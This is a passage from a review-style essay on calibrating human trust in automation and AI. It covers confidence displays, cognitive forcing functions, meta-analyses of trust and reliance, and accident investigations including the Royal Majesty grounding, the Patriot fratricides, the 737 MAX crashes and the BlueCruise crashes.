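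Before the main drive, average trust was similar with the warning (5.19) and without it (5.33), and chance could easily explain the difference. This is good news for a manufacturer worried about acceptance, but it is odd if the aim was calibration, since people who had just learned how the car could fail might be expected to trust it a little less. Perhaps the safe stop reassured them. The experiment measured trust in the car as a whole and did not test whether warned drivers watched the road more closely near white lorries, so it cannot show whether the warning reduced mistaken reliance or correct reliance.

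A warning is more likely to do so if it specifies the conditions for failure, as this one did. The general warning that Bahner and colleagues gave did little to prepare students for the first missed fault.

### Confidence displays and explanations

Unlike a warning, which covers a whole class of cases, a confidence display gives a figure for each case. In principle, this is what an operator needs to accept right advice and reject wrong advice. In a review of earlier work in *Using Mental Models to Understand the Effect of AI Transparency on Trust*, Parakh, Bowers and Feigh report that some experiments found that confidence displays improved calibration or performance, while others found no clear benefit.

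Parakh and colleagues suggest a reason the results are hard to compare. A low figure should make people rely less on that answer, but it may also raise their trust in the system by showing that it can detect when it may be wrong. An experiment that measures only overall trust could then show that the display increased trust, when its main benefit was that people rejected more bad answers.

When a language model doesn't give a confidence estimate, it usually offers a fluent explanation instead. Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues compared four kinds of support in 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), participants caught 16.2% of the model's errors when it explained its answers and 37.5% when it displayed its estimated probability of being right. The first version of the paper presented explanations as a trap that increases confidence and reliance.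 A revision in August reported that the differences in error recovery between the four kinds of support were not quite significant (p = 0.055) and concluded that no single kind works everywhere.

Even when shown the probability, people missed more than three in five errors. The percentages measure only how often people relied on wrong answers. A display that made people doubt every answer would also lead them to catch more errors, but they would reject good advice too. SmarterArticles concludes from the revised paper that explanations raise confidence without reliably raising accuracy, and that they help most when readers can check them. Patients, for example, can seldom test the explanation for a diagnosis the way programmers can test an explanation of code by running the code.

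Showing explanations selectively may help. Parakh and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which explaining only the high-confidence predictions reduced overtrust. That approach fails when a high-confidence prediction is wrong, because the error then comes with a persuasive argument.

*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their own judgement drifts towards the confidence an AI displays. A display that helps people judge the AI's reliability can therefore make them worse at judging their own. For example, suppose someone is right 60% of the time but believes the figure is 70%. If an AI displaying 90% confidence raises that belief to 80%, the person becomes more overconfident. An AI displaying 60% confidence would improve the same person's calibration.

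### Learning to correct an overconfident machine

The confidence that AI systems display is often too high, especially in language models. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn to correct for this. Their 200 participants watched coloured dots for one second. A simulated AI then named the colour with the most dots and stated its confidence, and participants judged whether it was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could do well only by learning what the stated confidence meant. The AI was right half the time, and participants received feedback after each of the 50 trials.

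| The AI's stated confidence | Right answers accepted, first and last ten trials | Wrong answers accepted, first and last ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 72% → 90% | 48% → 18% |
| Too high | 72% → 92% | 62% → 19% |
| Reversed (lower when right) | 51% → 73% | 68% → 35% |

*Results from Li and Steyvers. The 72% for the overconfident AI follows from their other figures. A fourth group, with an underconfident AI, improved in a similar way.*

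People learned to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, which calibration should achieve but a simple loss of trust would not. The experiment took about nine minutes.

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model that has two changing quantities. Baseline trust, *b*, is how far a person believes the AI whatever confidence it states. Sensitivity, *w*, is how much the stated figure matters to them. If the AI states a confidence *c*, the person's estimate *v* of the chance that it is right follows from

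log(*v*/(1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c*/(1 − *c*)).

After each trial, both quantities shift in proportion to how wrong the estimate was. When the AI states 50%, the last term is zero, so the estimate depends only on baseline trust, *b*. Participants began with *b* at about 0.6, so they took a stated 50% to mean a 65% chance that the AI was right. With the overconfident AI, *b* fell to −1.9 by the last trial, and they then took a stated 50% to mean a chance of about 13%. This change was in the right direction, because this AI was nearly always wrong when it stated 50%.

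In this task, at least, people learned most from whichever outcome revealed the bias in the AI's stated confidence, and they had no fixed tendency to give failures more weight. In the model, baseline trust in the overconfident AI shifted faster after wrong answers than after right ones (learning rates of 0.46 and 0.29). With the underconfident AI, it shifted much faster after right answers than after wrong ones (0.51 and 0.14).

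When the AI was more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, 44% of participants failed to learn this pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Most of those who failed ended up ignoring the stated confidence.

The conditions were favourable. Feedback was immediate, which it often is not at work, and the simulated AI's confidence separated right from wrong answers so well that a perfect learner could have judged 97% of them correctly. A language model may be about equally confident in its right and wrong answers, in which case practice with its stated confidence would not help a user learn which ones to reject.

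### Making people decide first

Confidence displays work only if people pay attention to them. Cognitive forcing functions make people think before they accept advice, for example by asking for their own answer before showing them the machine's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that these functions reduced overreliance significantly more than adding explanations to the AI's recommendations did.

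They also found that people tended to trust and like a design less when they performed better with it. A company that chose its interface by customer satisfaction might therefore drop the version that prevented the most errors. People with a high need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thinking, benefited most.

A reduction in mistaken reliance can also come at the expense of correct reliance. Suppose a prompt lowers people's acceptance of wrong advice from 50% to 30%, and their acceptance of right advice from 95% to 90%:

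| Accuracy of the machine | Extra wrong answers rejected per 100 cases | Extra right answers rejected per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 4 |
| 95% | 1 | 4.75 |

*An invented example.*

More generally, if the machine is right with probability *r*, the prompt adds more good rejections than bad ones only if it increases the rejection rate for wrong advice by more than *r*/(1 − *r*) times the increase for right advice. That ratio is 4 for a machine that is right 80% of the time and 19 for one that is right 95% of the time. A prompt that helped with the weaker AI of 2021 could therefore do harm with a much better model, unless accepting a wrong answer is far worse than rejecting a right one.

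Later experiments differ on how much effort such features demand. *Engaging with AI* (2025), a study of health decisions, found that asking users for feedback and having the AI ask them questions encouraged reflection but may have lowered both performance and trust, likely because of the extra effort and scrutiny. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which studied writing with an AI assistant, participants' reported workload did not differ significantly between forcing functions (p = 0.39) but did differ between writing tasks. A prompt may add little effort compared with a demanding task, and that effort may be easier to notice when people make many quick decisions.

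Rewards can also encourage people to think for themselves. In five experiments, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people difficult questions that they could always decline to answer. Access to AI advice nearly eliminated their willingness to decline. People with access were correct about a third as often as people without it, yet almost twice as confident. When the researchers rewarded right answers and penalised wrong ones, people sought and followed the advice less and answered more accurately. They also declined more often, though still much less often than people without AI.

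Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. This isolates mistaken reliance, but ignoring the AI was always the best policy, so the experiments cannot show whether the rewards made people more selective or only less willing to listen. Relying on AI can also help. In a Wharton School study that Dolan (2026) reported in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, people who adopted AI answers became more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

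### Cues when trust goes wrong

A prompt on every case takes time even when people already rely on the machine appropriately. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, proposed showing a cue only when the system detects a problem. In their online experiment, 116 people inspected roads for potholes with a simulated drone. They could use the drone's automatic inspection, whose reliability could change with the weather.

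The system compares the person's choices with how well the person and the automatic inspection can each do the task. For example, the person might find 70% of potholes, while the automatic inspection finds 90% in clear weather but only 50% in fog. Someone who keeps using the automatic inspection in fog probably overtrusts it, and someone who keeps inspecting by hand in clear weather probably undertrusts it. In either case, the system displays a cue that prompts the person to reconsider. Okamura and Yamada tested four types of cue. According to *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, a 2025 paper that reviews this work, these cues improved both trust and team performance.

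Because the method responds to both errors, it can raise reliance in clear weather and lower it in fog, which an apology or a general warning cannot do. The same review notes that constantly giving people information can increase their workload. It also describes a later method, Pred-RC, which predicts how displaying the system's confidence would change the person's reliance and uses that prediction to decide whether to display it.

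The method is difficult to apply because the system needs accurate estimates of its own reliability in the current conditions and of the person's ability. A cue at least leaves the decision with the person, who may have information that the system lacks. The method also treats reliance as a sign of trust, but someone may use the automatic inspection in fog because they are tired.

### Trust under mental load

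Most of these methods ask people to take in extra information, often while they are busy. Two projects from August 2026 address how this affects trust and reliance. *How Cognitive Load Affects Dynamic Trust Calibration in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) presents evidence that mental load affects some of the ways people update their trust from trial to trial during AI-assisted decisions, but not others. If that is right, a busy operator might notice that a machine has failed but miss what the failed case had in common with earlier ones. Cao (2026) registered a trial, *Cognitive Load and Reliance on AI Recommendations*, in which each participant completes eight reasoning tasks that vary in difficulty and in whether the AI's recommendation is correct. This design can show whether harder tasks make people follow all advice more or only make them worse at spotting bad advice.

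Trust can itself reduce effort. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals did a realistic data-analysis task with an AI agent. Those who trusted the agent more reported lower mental load, more confidence and greater satisfaction, but their work did not receive higher ratings. A study this small could have missed a moderate difference in quality. Still, the findings show why users may resist becoming more sceptical, since they would feel the extra effort at once and might never notice the errors they avoided.

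These calibration methods address cognitive trust because they supply evidence or make people examine it. Research on AI often deliberately excludes emotional trust. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, from October 2026, states that it does not examine emotional trust, and *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, from 2025, treats trust in AI as fundamentally cognitive. A confidence display would probably have little effect on the kind of attachment that McAllister thought could outlast the evidence for it.

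### When accurate trust makes decisions worse

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* estimates how much accuracy people could gain from better-calibrated trust. On ChatBench, a test of how well people answer questions with language models, AI help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, although people gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. Correcting this undertrust would add about 2.6 points with GPT-4o and almost nothing with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Both models are old, and correcting undertrust may help more with better ones.

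The same analysis shows that correcting trust alone can backfire when the person and the AI use the same evidence. Suppose a doctor judges that a scan favours disease by 3 to 1 and that the patient's history favours health by 5 to 1. Together, they favour health by 5 to 3. An AI that has seen only the scan also favours disease by 3 to 1. A doctor who trusts the AI and treats its reading as independent evidence counts the scan twice, gets odds of 9 to 5 in favour of disease, and makes the wrong diagnosis. A doctor who trusted the AI too little and ignored it would have made the right one. Raising this second doctor's trust to the level the AI deserves would therefore do harm, unless the doctor also learned what evidence the AI had used.

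## Pooled studies: does trust predict reliance and performance?

Calibrating trust is useful only if trust influences whether people rely on a machine, and if people whose trust matches the machine's ability get better results than people whose trust does not. Researchers often take both assumptions for granted. They can use meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, to check the first assumption and part of the second.

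### What raises trust

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) pooled studies of trust in robots published between 1996 and 2010. It sorted the possible influences on trust into features of the robot, the person and the environment. *A Meta-Analysis Of Factors Influencing The Development Of Trust In Automation* (Schaefer, Chen and colleagues, 2016) did the same for automation of all kinds.

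| Influence on trust | Robots (2011) | All automation (2016) |
|---|---|---|
| All factors together | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| The machine | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| The person | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| The environment | 0.11 | Too few studies |

*Average correlations with trust, from Hancock and colleagues and Schaefer and colleagues.*

A robot's performance, such as its reliability and false alarm rate, had the strongest influence on trust, with a correlation of 0.34. This is encouraging because trust can only be calibrated if it responds to what the machine does.

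The weak correlations between human factors and trust are less conclusive than they look. Schaefer and colleagues also pooled experiments that compared groups, and in those, human factors had almost as large an effect (0.49 standard deviations) as the machine did (0.53). Hancock and colleagues warned that their result for human factors came from few studies and might change. In 2021 Alexandra Kaplan and colleagues pooled 65 articles on trust in AI and found that the person, the AI and the context all predicted trust. *Evolving Trust in Robots*, also from 2021, extends the 2011 review of robots.

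All four reviews are about the causes of trust. Hancock and colleagues excluded studies in which researchers manipulated trust to measure its effects, so their figures cannot show whether trust changes what people do.

### Trust and reliance across people

Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, looked for published studies that had measured trust with a questionnaire and reliance from behaviour. Ten publications supplied 25 correlations between the two. The average correlation was 0.15, so differences in trust accounted for about 2% of the variation in reliance between people. Weighting each correlation by its number of participants raises the average to 0.16.

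The individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, and the highest came from an experiment with six people. One 2020 publication has about half the weight in the weighted average. Still, Patton and Wickens (2024) also describe the average correlation as "quite low" in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, the journal version of the review.

Measurement error is unlikely to explain such a weak link. If the trust questionnaires had a reliability of 0.9 and the measures of behaviour only 0.6, the corrected correlation would be 0.15 / √(0.9 × 0.6), or 0.20.

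This is a good reason not to use reliance as a measure of trust, but it is weaker evidence against the theory that trust guides reliance, because it comes from comparing different people. Suppose one operator trusts a machine at 80 out of 100 and her own skill at 90, while a colleague trusts the machine at 60 and his own skill at 40. If each relies on whichever they trust more, she works by hand and he uses the machine. If an improved version then raises her trust in the machine to 95, she will start to use it too. Trust guides both operators' choices, even though at first she trusted the machine more than he did and relied on it less.

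A fairer test is whether reliance changes when trust does. In the experiments Patton reviewed, both rose when the machine became more reliable, though Patton and Wickens found that trust ratings rose twice as fast as reliance. A 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues found a similar ratio for transparency, which means showing users what a machine is doing and why. Short (2026) reports in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* that transparency had an effect of 0.81 on trust and 0.45 on reliance. A designer who judges a new display by its effect on trust ratings may therefore expect too large a change in behaviour.

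Even when trust and reliance rise together, trust may not be the cause. When a machine performs better, people may rate it as more trustworthy and, separately, learn that using it is worthwhile. Patton cites three analyses in which trust helped to explain the link between a machine's reliability and people's reliance on it. These results support the theory that trust affects reliance, but only an experiment that changed trust without changing the machine's performance could distinguish between the two explanations.

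### Self-confidence, workload and the effort of checking

Patton later ran three experiments in which people could choose whether to use automation while managing a simulated warehouse or identifying hostile ships. The more their trust in the automation exceeded their confidence in themselves, the more they used it.

Self-confidence can be as badly calibrated as trust. Patton cites a 1995 study that found no correlation between how accurate people were on their own and how much they used automation. In a 2000 study, people felt more confident in their performance if they had done the task by hand before trying the automation. Trainers could therefore change how much operators rely on a machine by changing the order of the lessons.

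Workload matters too, because a busy operator may have to hand over a task whether or not they trust the machine. Short reports that Ku and colleagues found in 2025 that trust predicted reliance better when workload was low. In Patton's first experiment, a harder task did not increase the use of automation, but it did not lower people's self-confidence either. The second experiment had four levels of difficulty, and use differed between the easiest and the hardest. In the third, perceived workload influenced use.

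Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 US Army aviators averaging about 2,200 flight hours each. In four five-minute trials, they handled four simulated cockpit tasks at once. They could switch on automation for any task, and a prompt suggested it when their performance dropped. Neither their general tendency to trust automation nor their trust rating after each trial predicted how long they left automation on. Workload did predict whether they followed the prompts, with average ratings of 20.8 when they did and 15.9 when they did not.

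With only 17 people, however, a correlation would have to be nearly 0.5 to reach significance, so the study could not have detected a link as weak as the pooled 0.15.

The effort of checking also affects how closely behaviour follows trust. Patton analysed monitoring separately from use and found that people who trusted a machine more watched it less, with an average correlation of −0.31. Patton suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust, but the average comes from two studies with a total of 41 people. A third study, of 45 people, found a positive correlation (0.35). Its participants had to click to reveal more information and then work out what it meant, which takes more effort than glancing at a display. If checking is a lot of work, people may skip it even when they have doubts.

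### Scoring appropriate reliance

Researchers often test whether people rely on a machine in the right cases by asking for their own answer, showing them the AI's advice and then asking for a final answer. The cases that matter are those where either the person's first answer or the AI's advice is right, but not both.

Suppose the first kind occurs 40 times and the second 10 times. One user switches to the AI's answer in 28 of the 40 cases, a rate of 0.70, and keeps their own answer in 4 of the 10, a rate of 0.40. Researchers call these rates relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Another user has the same disagreements but is better at telling them apart:

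| | First user | Second user |
|---|---|---|
| Switched when the AI was right (40 cases) | 28 (0.70) | 34 (0.85) |
| Held firm when the AI was wrong (10 cases) | 4 (0.40) | 10 (1.00) |
| Ended up agreeing with the AI (50 cases) | 34 (68%) | 34 (68%) |
| Ended up right (50 cases) | 32 (64%) | 44 (88%) |

*An invented example.*

The two users agree with the AI equally often, so reporting only the agreement rate would hide the difference between them. The first user accepts 70% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice, and so barely distinguishes between the two. Accepting all the advice would have made this user right in 80% of the disagreements instead of 64%. The second user does better than both the AI and their own first answers.

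The two rates also have drawbacks. Asking users for an answer before showing them the advice is a way to make them think, as in the experiments on cognitive forcing functions, so they may be more selective about which advice they accept in the study than at work. The method also requires a known right answer for each case. It does not suit tasks such as having an AI agent write a whole report, because the user has no first answer to compare with the agent's.

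Trust is no easier to measure than reliance. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) found no agreed definition of appropriate trust. One of the earliest studies, by Bauhs and Cooke (1994), defined calibration as the relation between a user's reliance and the system's reliability. Under that definition, calibrated trust and appropriate reliance are the same thing, so nobody could test whether one leads to the other.

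### When relying on a machine helps

Whether reliance improves performance depends first on how reliable the machine is. In 2007 Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled studies of imperfect diagnostic aids, such as alarms, and estimated that an aid less than about 70% reliable is worse than no aid.

The threshold is an average for the tasks in those studies, so a person who is right 55% of the time alone could still gain from an aid that is right 65% of the time. The threshold is also hard to apply to a language model, which may be almost always right on one kind of question and seldom right on another.

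The estimate offers some support for calibration. Someone who knew that an aid was poor could ignore it and lose only the time spent looking at it. If people do worse with a poor aid than without one, they are probably relying on it too much, although distraction may also hurt their performance.

People also get less than they could from good aids. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* compared people's accuracy with the predictions of several models of how a person and an aid could combine their judgements. People performed about as well as the two least efficient models predicted, well short of the statistical ideal. It made little difference whether the aid gave a graded judgement or a simple yes or no.

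Short found the same shortfall in two experiments, in which 208 and 163 participants decided whether to close a school because of forecast snow. When the forecasts were 90% reliable instead of 70%, participants trusted them more, relied on them more and made more accurate decisions. But they still tended to rely on the 90% reliable forecasts less than they should have.

In the US Army study, aviators who left the automation on for an extra 10% of the time scored about one point higher on average. The aviators left it on for about as long when it was 70% reliable as when it was 90% reliable. Because they chose when to use it, the higher scores may partly reflect when and for which tasks they switched it on.

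### Do well-calibrated users perform better?

These results suggest that people lose accuracy by relying on machines in the wrong cases, but they do not show that people with better-calibrated trust perform better. Merritt, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?*, tested that link directly with an aid whose reliability rose from 80% to 95% in five-point steps for some participants and fell over the same range for others. Calibration was barely related to how well participants did the task or to how many of the aid's failures they caught.

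Bauhs and Cooke had found a similar gap in 1994. Information about an expert system, a program that gives specialist advice, helped users judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

The weak link between trust and reliance may be one reason. Suppose trust correlates at 0.15 with reliance, reliance correlates at 0.5 with performance, and trust affects performance only through reliance. Trust and performance would then correlate at 0.15 × 0.5, or 0.075, and a study would need about 1,400 people to have a good chance of detecting it. This calculation is about the level of trust, but calibration, too, can improve decisions only through reliance.

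The range of reliability in Merritt and colleagues' experiment may be another. Someone who is right 70% of the time alone and cannot tell which of the aid's answers are wrong should accept every answer, whether the aid is 80% or 95% reliable. This person should therefore make the same decisions whether their trust follows each change in reliability exactly or stays at 85%. Calibration would matter more if the aid's reliability fell below 70%, since the right decision would then change.

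### Comfort with delegating to an AI agent

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* provides newer evidence from 20 professionals who worked with an AI agent built on the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6. They had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, using data that did not record who had left. Before they began, they answered four questions about their trust in AI and their comfort with delegating work to it, and the researchers combined the answers into one score.

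Participants with higher scores were more confident in their results (a correlation of 0.68) and rated their own success higher (0.45), but their work was not significantly more complete or more valid. With so few participants, a correlation below about 0.45 would not have been significant.

This confidence was risky because the data had no record of who had left, and the agent tended to construct one from the same data it then used to make predictions. The resulting model appeared to be about 90% accurate or better, but the figure was meaningless because the reasoning was circular. Of the 15 participants who produced a model, 11 made this error, and none of the 11 noticed it.

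Participants' behavior was a better guide than their self-reports. Two researchers rated how much of the decision-making each participant had kept. Those who stayed more involved understood their results better (0.73) but produced less complete work (−0.59). Participants had described their usual level of involvement beforehand. Of the 12 with less expertise in data science, seven were less involved than they had claimed, and none were more involved. The unfamiliar task may explain some of the difference.

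The score measured how willing people were to trust AI in general. A participant with a high score could be right to trust the agent on some parts of the analysis but trust it too much on the missing record. The study therefore tests whether more trust leads to better work, which is not a claim of calibration theory.

### Are overall trust ratings too coarse?

Supporters of calibration can make the same point about most of the pooled evidence. A single trust rating doesn't show how trust differs between functions and situations, which Lee and See called specificity. Its failure to predict reliance or performance may therefore be mostly because it measures trust too coarsely.

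The aviators' behaviour fits this reply. Without being prompted, they switched on the automation for managing resources in 59 of 68 trials and for tracking a target in 51, but for communications in only 25 and for monitoring the aircraft's systems in 24. A single trust rating per trial, covering all four tasks, could not have predicted these differences between tasks. It could have predicted the total time they used the automation, but it did not.

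Trust ratings and reliability are also on different scales, so researchers can't tell whether a trust rating of 5 out of 7 is too high for a machine that is right 80% of the time until they decide what a 5 means. Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025) are trying to solve this in *Quantifying Calibration*, using a cooperative game between a person and a robot to measure trust, reliance and the system's capability on scales with a true zero.

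Studies that work case by case have had more encouraging results. In Li and Steyvers's experiment, people who learned what an AI's stated confidence meant accepted more of its right answers and fewer of its wrong ones. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) bases an indicator on an algorithm that learns from past results which choice gives the highest reward in each situation. The indicator led to higher rewards in every test, but the researchers treated these as a sign of better calibration, so their results cannot independently show that calibration produced them.

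Finer measures also have a problem, because asking people how much they trust one particular answer is close to asking whether it is right. Their reply will predict whether they accept the answer, but almost by definition. Similarly, McAllister's questions about monitoring a colleague turned out to measure distrust in other words.

A better test would have aviators rate in advance their trust in the automation for each of the four tasks, and their confidence in doing each task themselves. Researchers could then check whether the ratings predict which tasks the aviators hand over, and whether aviators with better-matched ratings score higher. If trust in each function predicted reliance no better than one overall rating does, it would be hard to keep blaming the questionnaire.

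## Accident investigations

After a serious accident, investigators use recorders, wreckage and testimony to reconstruct what people relied on when lives were at stake. Experimenters can ask people how much they trust a machine, but usually when little depends on the answer. The accidents below involved a ship, a missile system, an airliner and a partly automated car. In each, people's understanding of the machine was wrong or incomplete in a different way.

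### A ship that lost its satellite signal

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island. It was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the causes in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

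Soon after departure, the antenna cable of the ship's GPS receiver had come loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from speed and heading. The autopilot treated these estimates as satellite positions and stopped correcting for wind and current, so the ship drifted west. According to the NTSB, the crew failed to notice for "more than 34 hours", roughly the whole voyage, since the ship's log shows the signal finally disappeared about 33 hours before the grounding.

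The officers believed that the GPS was accurate and that a loud alarm would warn them if it failed. Their experience supported both beliefs. The GPS had been reliable for three and a half years, and earlier interruptions had usually set off the autopilot's alarm and made the radar map jump about. The alarm sounded when the receiver's position differed by more than 200 metres from one that the autopilot calculated by dead reckoning. Once the receiver was using dead reckoning too, both calculations used the same speed and heading data, so they agreed and the alarm stayed silent. The failure therefore looked like normal operation to officers who had learned to recognise a different kind.

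The manufacturers had also made different assumptions. Raytheon's receiver marked its data as invalid, but STN Atlas had not programmed the autopilot to check for that mark. The receiver displayed the letters "DR" and "SOL", which the officers understood, but in small characters on a unit in the chart room behind the main console. It also chirped for one second, but the installer had left its connection for a louder external alarm unused.

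Comparing the GPS position with an independent one would have revealed the error. The ship had a second navigation receiver, Loran-C, which used land-based radio stations and showed the correct position after the grounding. The chief officer testified that he compared the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 and found their positions about a mile apart. This is hard to believe, because within the next hour or so he passed a buoy that was probably 15 miles from the one he was expecting. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the receivers. The captain required officers to plot the ship's position on a chart every hour, but they took the positions from the GPS, so the plots contained the same error.

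One observation seemed to confirm the mistake. The chief officer expected to see the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, and a radar target appeared at about the right time, bearing and distance. The target was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck and matched only by coincidence. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye.

The second officer, who took over at 20:00, had clearer warnings. He never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had, later explaining that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". When lookouts reported high red lights, which were on Nantucket, and then blue and white water ahead, he acknowledged both reports but took no action. The depth alarm might have alerted him up to 40 minutes before the grounding, but it was still at its harbour setting of zero.

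The NTSB described the officers as "sailing the map display". It named their overreliance on automation as a probable cause, along with inadequate training by the cruise line, poor design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the warnings.

### Aircraft that looked like missiles

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. A Patriot battery tracks objects by radar, classifies them and fires missiles to intercept them. Operators see the computer's output as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory body, reported that the system had classified one aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The operators therefore believed they were under missile attack.

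Friendly aircraft should have identified themselves by answering a coded radio signal. But this identification system "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, so the lack of an answer was weak evidence that an aircraft was hostile. Operators might also have caught the mistake with information from other radars, but the Defense Science Board found the links between systems so poor that a battery could be "very much alone". In its 2004 inquiry into the loss of the Tornado, Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the battery's communications equipment was still in transit and that its crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

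The British inquiry also found that the crew's training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than false alarms. The Defense Science Board reported that operators "were trained to trust the system's software". Their overtrust was therefore partly learned in training.

In *Patriot = H.A.L.?* (2004), Robert Riggs, a television reporter embedded with a Patriot battery, recalled operators wondering whether the targets they saw were real. Some were friendly aircraft that appeared as incoming missiles, and others did not exist at all. To tell which icons to believe, the operators would have needed to know the system's error boundary, such as the flight paths that made an aircraft look like a missile.

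False alarms were also likely to matter in this war because enemy missiles were rare. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, but there were only nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. The two aircraft shot down represent one in about 20,500 flights but two of the 11 targets engaged, which matches the 18% "fratricide rate" that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

The Defense Science Board cautioned that the data were often too limited to establish exactly what had failed. It recommended fixing the identification system, sharing information better between air defence systems and giving operators more control. More control would help only if operators also had the information to recognise when the computer was wrong.

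### A function the pilots had not been told about

A Boeing 737 MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea on 29 October 2018, and another operated by Ethiopian Airlines crashed on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. Both aircraft had a function called MCAS, which moved the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and on both flights that sensor gave false readings.

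The Lion Air pilots could neither overtrust nor undertrust MCAS, because their manuals did not describe it. In a 2021 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the US aviation regulator about MCAS. As a result, the regulator left MCAS out of a report on pilot training, and US airlines' manuals and training materials omitted it too.

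The pilots could see when the stabiliser moved, because wheels beside their seats turn with it. They also already had a checklist for switching off the stabiliser's electric motor if it ran out of control. But MCAS ran intermittently, stopping when a pilot used the switches on the control column to raise the nose and starting again five seconds after the pilot released them. The faulty sensor also set off a stall warning and caused the instruments to show conflicting speeds and altitudes. The captain counteracted MCAS more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer.

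Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee concluded in 2019 that the missing information made it harder for the pilots to respond. The nine contributing factors it listed also included reliance on a single sensor and faulty maintenance. Boeing's picture of the pilots was also inaccurate. A separate 2019 NTSB report found that the company had assumed pilots would recognise and correct unwanted MCAS movements, but had tested this in simulators without the other alarms that a failed sensor would cause.

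After the first accident and before the Ethiopian Airlines crash, Boeing and the US regulator had told airlines what the malfunction looked like and instructed pilots to switch off the electric motor. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, the pilots did so, but then could not move the stabiliser by hand. The aircraft was flying very fast, which makes the manual wheel hard to turn. The flight data suggest that they switched the motor back on, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again. By then, pilots could know that MCAS existed and how to stop it, but they also needed to know that the manual backup might be unusable at high speed.

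### A car that ignored stationary vehicles

Two Ford Mustang Mach-Es crashed into stationary vehicles in early 2024, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia, killing three people. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed on certain mapped highways. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must keep watching the road. The NTSB published its findings in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

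The San Antonio driver was following navigation directions at about 75 mph at night when his car hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane. The car's data show that he looked mainly at the navigation screen during the last five seconds. The report gives his total time looking at the road as no more than 0.4 seconds in one passage and about one second in another. He told Ford that he had "definitely" been paying attention.

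The car was very unlikely to stop, whatever the driver believed about its abilities. Above 65 mph, its adaptive cruise control, which adjusts speed to the traffic ahead, does not slow down for stationary vehicles that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this design to avoid sudden braking for objects such as signs and bridges. Ford also did not expect the car's separate emergency braking system to recognise a stationary vehicle reliably at night and at highway speed. The owner's manual warned drivers to keep their eyes on the road but did not mention the 65 mph limit. Ford could have explained this error boundary in one sentence, although those of many machines are hard to describe.

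The driver had a clear view of the Honda for about 12 seconds on a straight, lit road, and another driver had recently changed lanes to avoid it. His car twice warned him to look at the road, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. But its monitoring system gave this warning only after he had looked away for five continuous seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. In the final five seconds, the system classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence, although he was not supervising the car properly.

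In Philadelphia, the driver was travelling at about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol level at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the legal limit of 0.08. A camera image showed her holding what looked like a phone in front of her. The monitoring system registered her as looking at the road because it could not distinguish the road from an object in the same line of sight. She told police that the car was in "auto drive" mode, which suggests, but does not prove, that she thought it could drive itself.

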